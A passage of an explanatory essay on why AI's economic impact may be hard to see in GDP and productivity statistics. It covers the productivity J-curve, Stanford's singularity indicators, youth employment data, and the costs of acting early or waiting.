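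Better tests might not remove the uncertainty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Free services, reorganization and new goods

Even AI that millions of people use may add little to GDP. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) note in *Making AI Count* that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. So only about 4 percent of users were paying for that service, and the national accounts do not show what the others gained.

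AI can also reduce measured output while making people better off. Suppose a patient pays $150 to see a doctor about a harmless rash. If a free chatbot gives equally good advice the next time, the patient saves money and time, but GDP is $150 lower until the patient spends the money on something else. Coyle and Poquiz think such savings could slow measured GDP and productivity growth in the short run, although total output may eventually rise. They also warn that statistics can show a transformation only after long delays, because statisticians first have to update their classifications and even their concepts. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports the economist Michael Spence's view that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics.

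Earlier technologies also brought benefits that GDP missed, however. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, cite four studies that found mismeasurement was not the main cause of the slowdown after 2004. If the missing part stays at, say, 5 percent of GDP, measured growth is still correct. To hide a 3-percentage-point rise in growth for ten years, the missing part would have to grow by an amount equal to about a third of measured GDP. Free chatbots alone are unlikely to be worth that much.

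Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the more likely explanation for slow growth during rapid technical progress is that companies need time to reorganize. This can make productivity fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company works the same number of hours every year. In the second year, it moves 5 percent of them from production to redesigning its work around AI. In the third year, everyone returns to production and the new methods raise output.

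| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 95 | 110 |
| Value of the redesign, which statisticians do not count | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Measured productivity growth | | −5% | +16% |
| Growth including the redesign | | 0% | +10% |

Measured productivity growth is too low in the second year and too high in the third. An analyst with data only through the second year might conclude that AI had failed, and one who looked only at the third year might expect too much of it. Growth can be mismeasured in the same way across a whole economy when companies spend a growing share of their time on reorganization. If that share rises by half a percentage point a year for three years, a 1-point rise in productivity growth shows up in the data as only half a point.

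Under the J-curve, weak data can precede a boom, but a useless technology would also produce weak data. To tell the two apart, economists would need evidence that companies are reorganizing and that the first to do so are beginning to gain. If the J-curve is right, the returns are only delayed and should eventually appear in output.

New goods could keep measured growth low for longer, even with perfect statistics. GDP growth is an average of the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by its share of spending. In a simple model, an economy at first makes only one good and grows 2 percent a year. A breakthrough then automates all production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years, productivity grows 30 percent a year in both industries, and people spend all their extra income on the new good, until it takes 66 of every 67 dollars. After that, output of the old good doubles every year,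 but output of the new good stops growing. GDP growth is then:

(1/67) × 100 + (66/67) × 0 = 1.5 percent

Growth is lower than before the breakthrough, although people are far richer and output of the old good doubles every year. But GDP grew 30 percent a year while the new good was taking over, and statisticians would have noticed that within one quarter. The model therefore shows that rapid technical progress need not keep growth high forever, but it doesn't show that a break could go unnoticed. Growth would stay low throughout only if people moved their spending to slow-growing new goods as fast as AI made the old ones cheap.

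A milder version of this is common. If the price of computing falls 90 percent and people use ten times as much, they spend the same amount as before. If they use only five times as much, spending halves and computing gets a smaller weight in GDP growth. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, notes that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant for decades. He thinks AI is somewhat more likely to transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected than to take over the economy.

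### Where a broad transformation should appear

A change that affects most of the economy would likely appear in at least one official series. If companies produce much more, output rises. If they build data centers and robots first, investment rises. If they replace workers without producing more, labor's share of income falls and capital's share rises.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) turned this reasoning into tests for six signs that a singularity was near. He uses "singularity" for a point after which information technology and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. According to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the tests suggested that it would not come before 2100. For instance, productivity growth was slowing, but it should have been accelerating if a singularity were near.

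Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows three of the six signs and adds others. Its update of July 1, 2026 gives these results:

| Nordhaus's sign | Stanford's evidence |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | Neutral for both labor productivity and TFP |
| Capital's share of income rises | Strong |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
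| Capital can easily replace labor | Not tracked, because timely estimates are hard to make |
| Capital grows faster than output | Not tracked, because AI could change the ratio in either direction |
| Gains outside the national accounts grow | Not tracked, because no regular estimates exist |

In July, the evidence was strong for two of Stanford's 12 indicators, mild for four and neutral for six. Output growth was neutral, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes an earlier version, which had two strong, three mild and seven neutral results as of May. The lab rated real interest rates neutral then, but in July it rated them mild evidence because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and so demand higher interest.

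The "strong" label can be misleading. The lab compares each indicator's average over the latest year with a range of values simulated from data through 2019. It counts a result above 95 percent of the simulated values as strong evidence and one above 80 percent as mild. But it centers the range on the indicator's trend value for 2010, so a series that has kept rising at its old pace can end up far above the range. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital, continued a rise that began long before modern AI. They are consistent with a transformation but are poor evidence of a break since 2022.

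If nothing had changed and each range were centered correctly, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would still show mild or strong evidence by chance at any time. Six did in July, but several of them measure closely related things.

The tracker could also miss a real change. If quarterly productivity growth varies as much as in the scenarios above, a 1-point rise would have only about a 17 percent chance of counting as strong evidence after a year, and a 3-point rise about a 66 percent chance. The neutral results for productivity are therefore fairly good evidence against a large rise over the previous year, but little evidence against a small one.

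Private data can give earlier hints. The lab also tracks jobs at 25,000 firms using records from ADP, a payroll company. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. For workers of all ages, employment has grown 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed.

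Young workers held 7.4 percent of the jobs in this sample. If 38 percent of them were in the most exposed occupations, like workers in general, the gap of 5.8 points would affect total job growth by only:

0.074 × 0.38 × 5.8 ≈ 0.16 points a year

A large change for one group can therefore be almost invisible in the national figures. But the cause of the decline in junior hiring is disputed. The lab cites research that attributes it to remote work, and Yale studies that found no link between exposure to AI and total employment.

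### The costs of waiting and of false alarms

Governments can prepare before the data are conclusive, as Greenspan did when he trusted reports from companies over the official productivity figures. How much evidence they need depends on what each mistake would cost. If *p* is the probability of a sharp break, *W* the extra harm from being unprepared for one, and *F* the cost of preparing for one that never comes, preparing is worthwhile when:

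p > F / (F + W)

If being unprepared would do four times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 20 percent. Erdil's estimate for the next few years is also 20 percent, and Kokotajlo's is well above it. At these probabilities, whether to act depends more on the relative harms than on which of them is right. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo do not see their probabilities as very far apart, and that both think society needs a serious plan.

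The choice of test also depends on these costs. The dates in the three scenarios assume that analysts accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If they accepted 20 percent, they would need 24 quarters instead of 52 to detect a 1-point rise, and 3 instead of 6 to detect a 3-point rise, but the alarms would be less reliable. If the probability of a break was 20 percent beforehand, an alarm would be correct four times in five with the stricter test and half the time with the looser one.

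Acting on a false alarm can be expensive. Suppose AI would raise annual growth from 2 to 4.5 percent, but a government that fears a catastrophe needlessly halts AI development for a year. Output would then be about 2.4 percent lower in every later year than without the halt, a loss of roughly $700 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. A government that wrongly expects an AI boom may borrow against tax revenue that never arrives.

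Some preparations would be much less disruptive than a halt. Jack Clark reports that about 1,337 people at leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Developing such tools does not commit anyone to using them. Governments could also pass laws that take effect only if an indicator crosses a set level, such as a law that starts payments to households when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. This would speed up the response once the statistics showed the crossing, but they would not show it any sooner. If Kokotajlo is right about the order of events, an economic trigger could come too late, and governments would need one based on what AI systems can do.

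Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience, the ability to adapt to unforeseen effects. They also plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They think such capabilities are necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, so even after a warning, it would be unclear how soon the economy would change.
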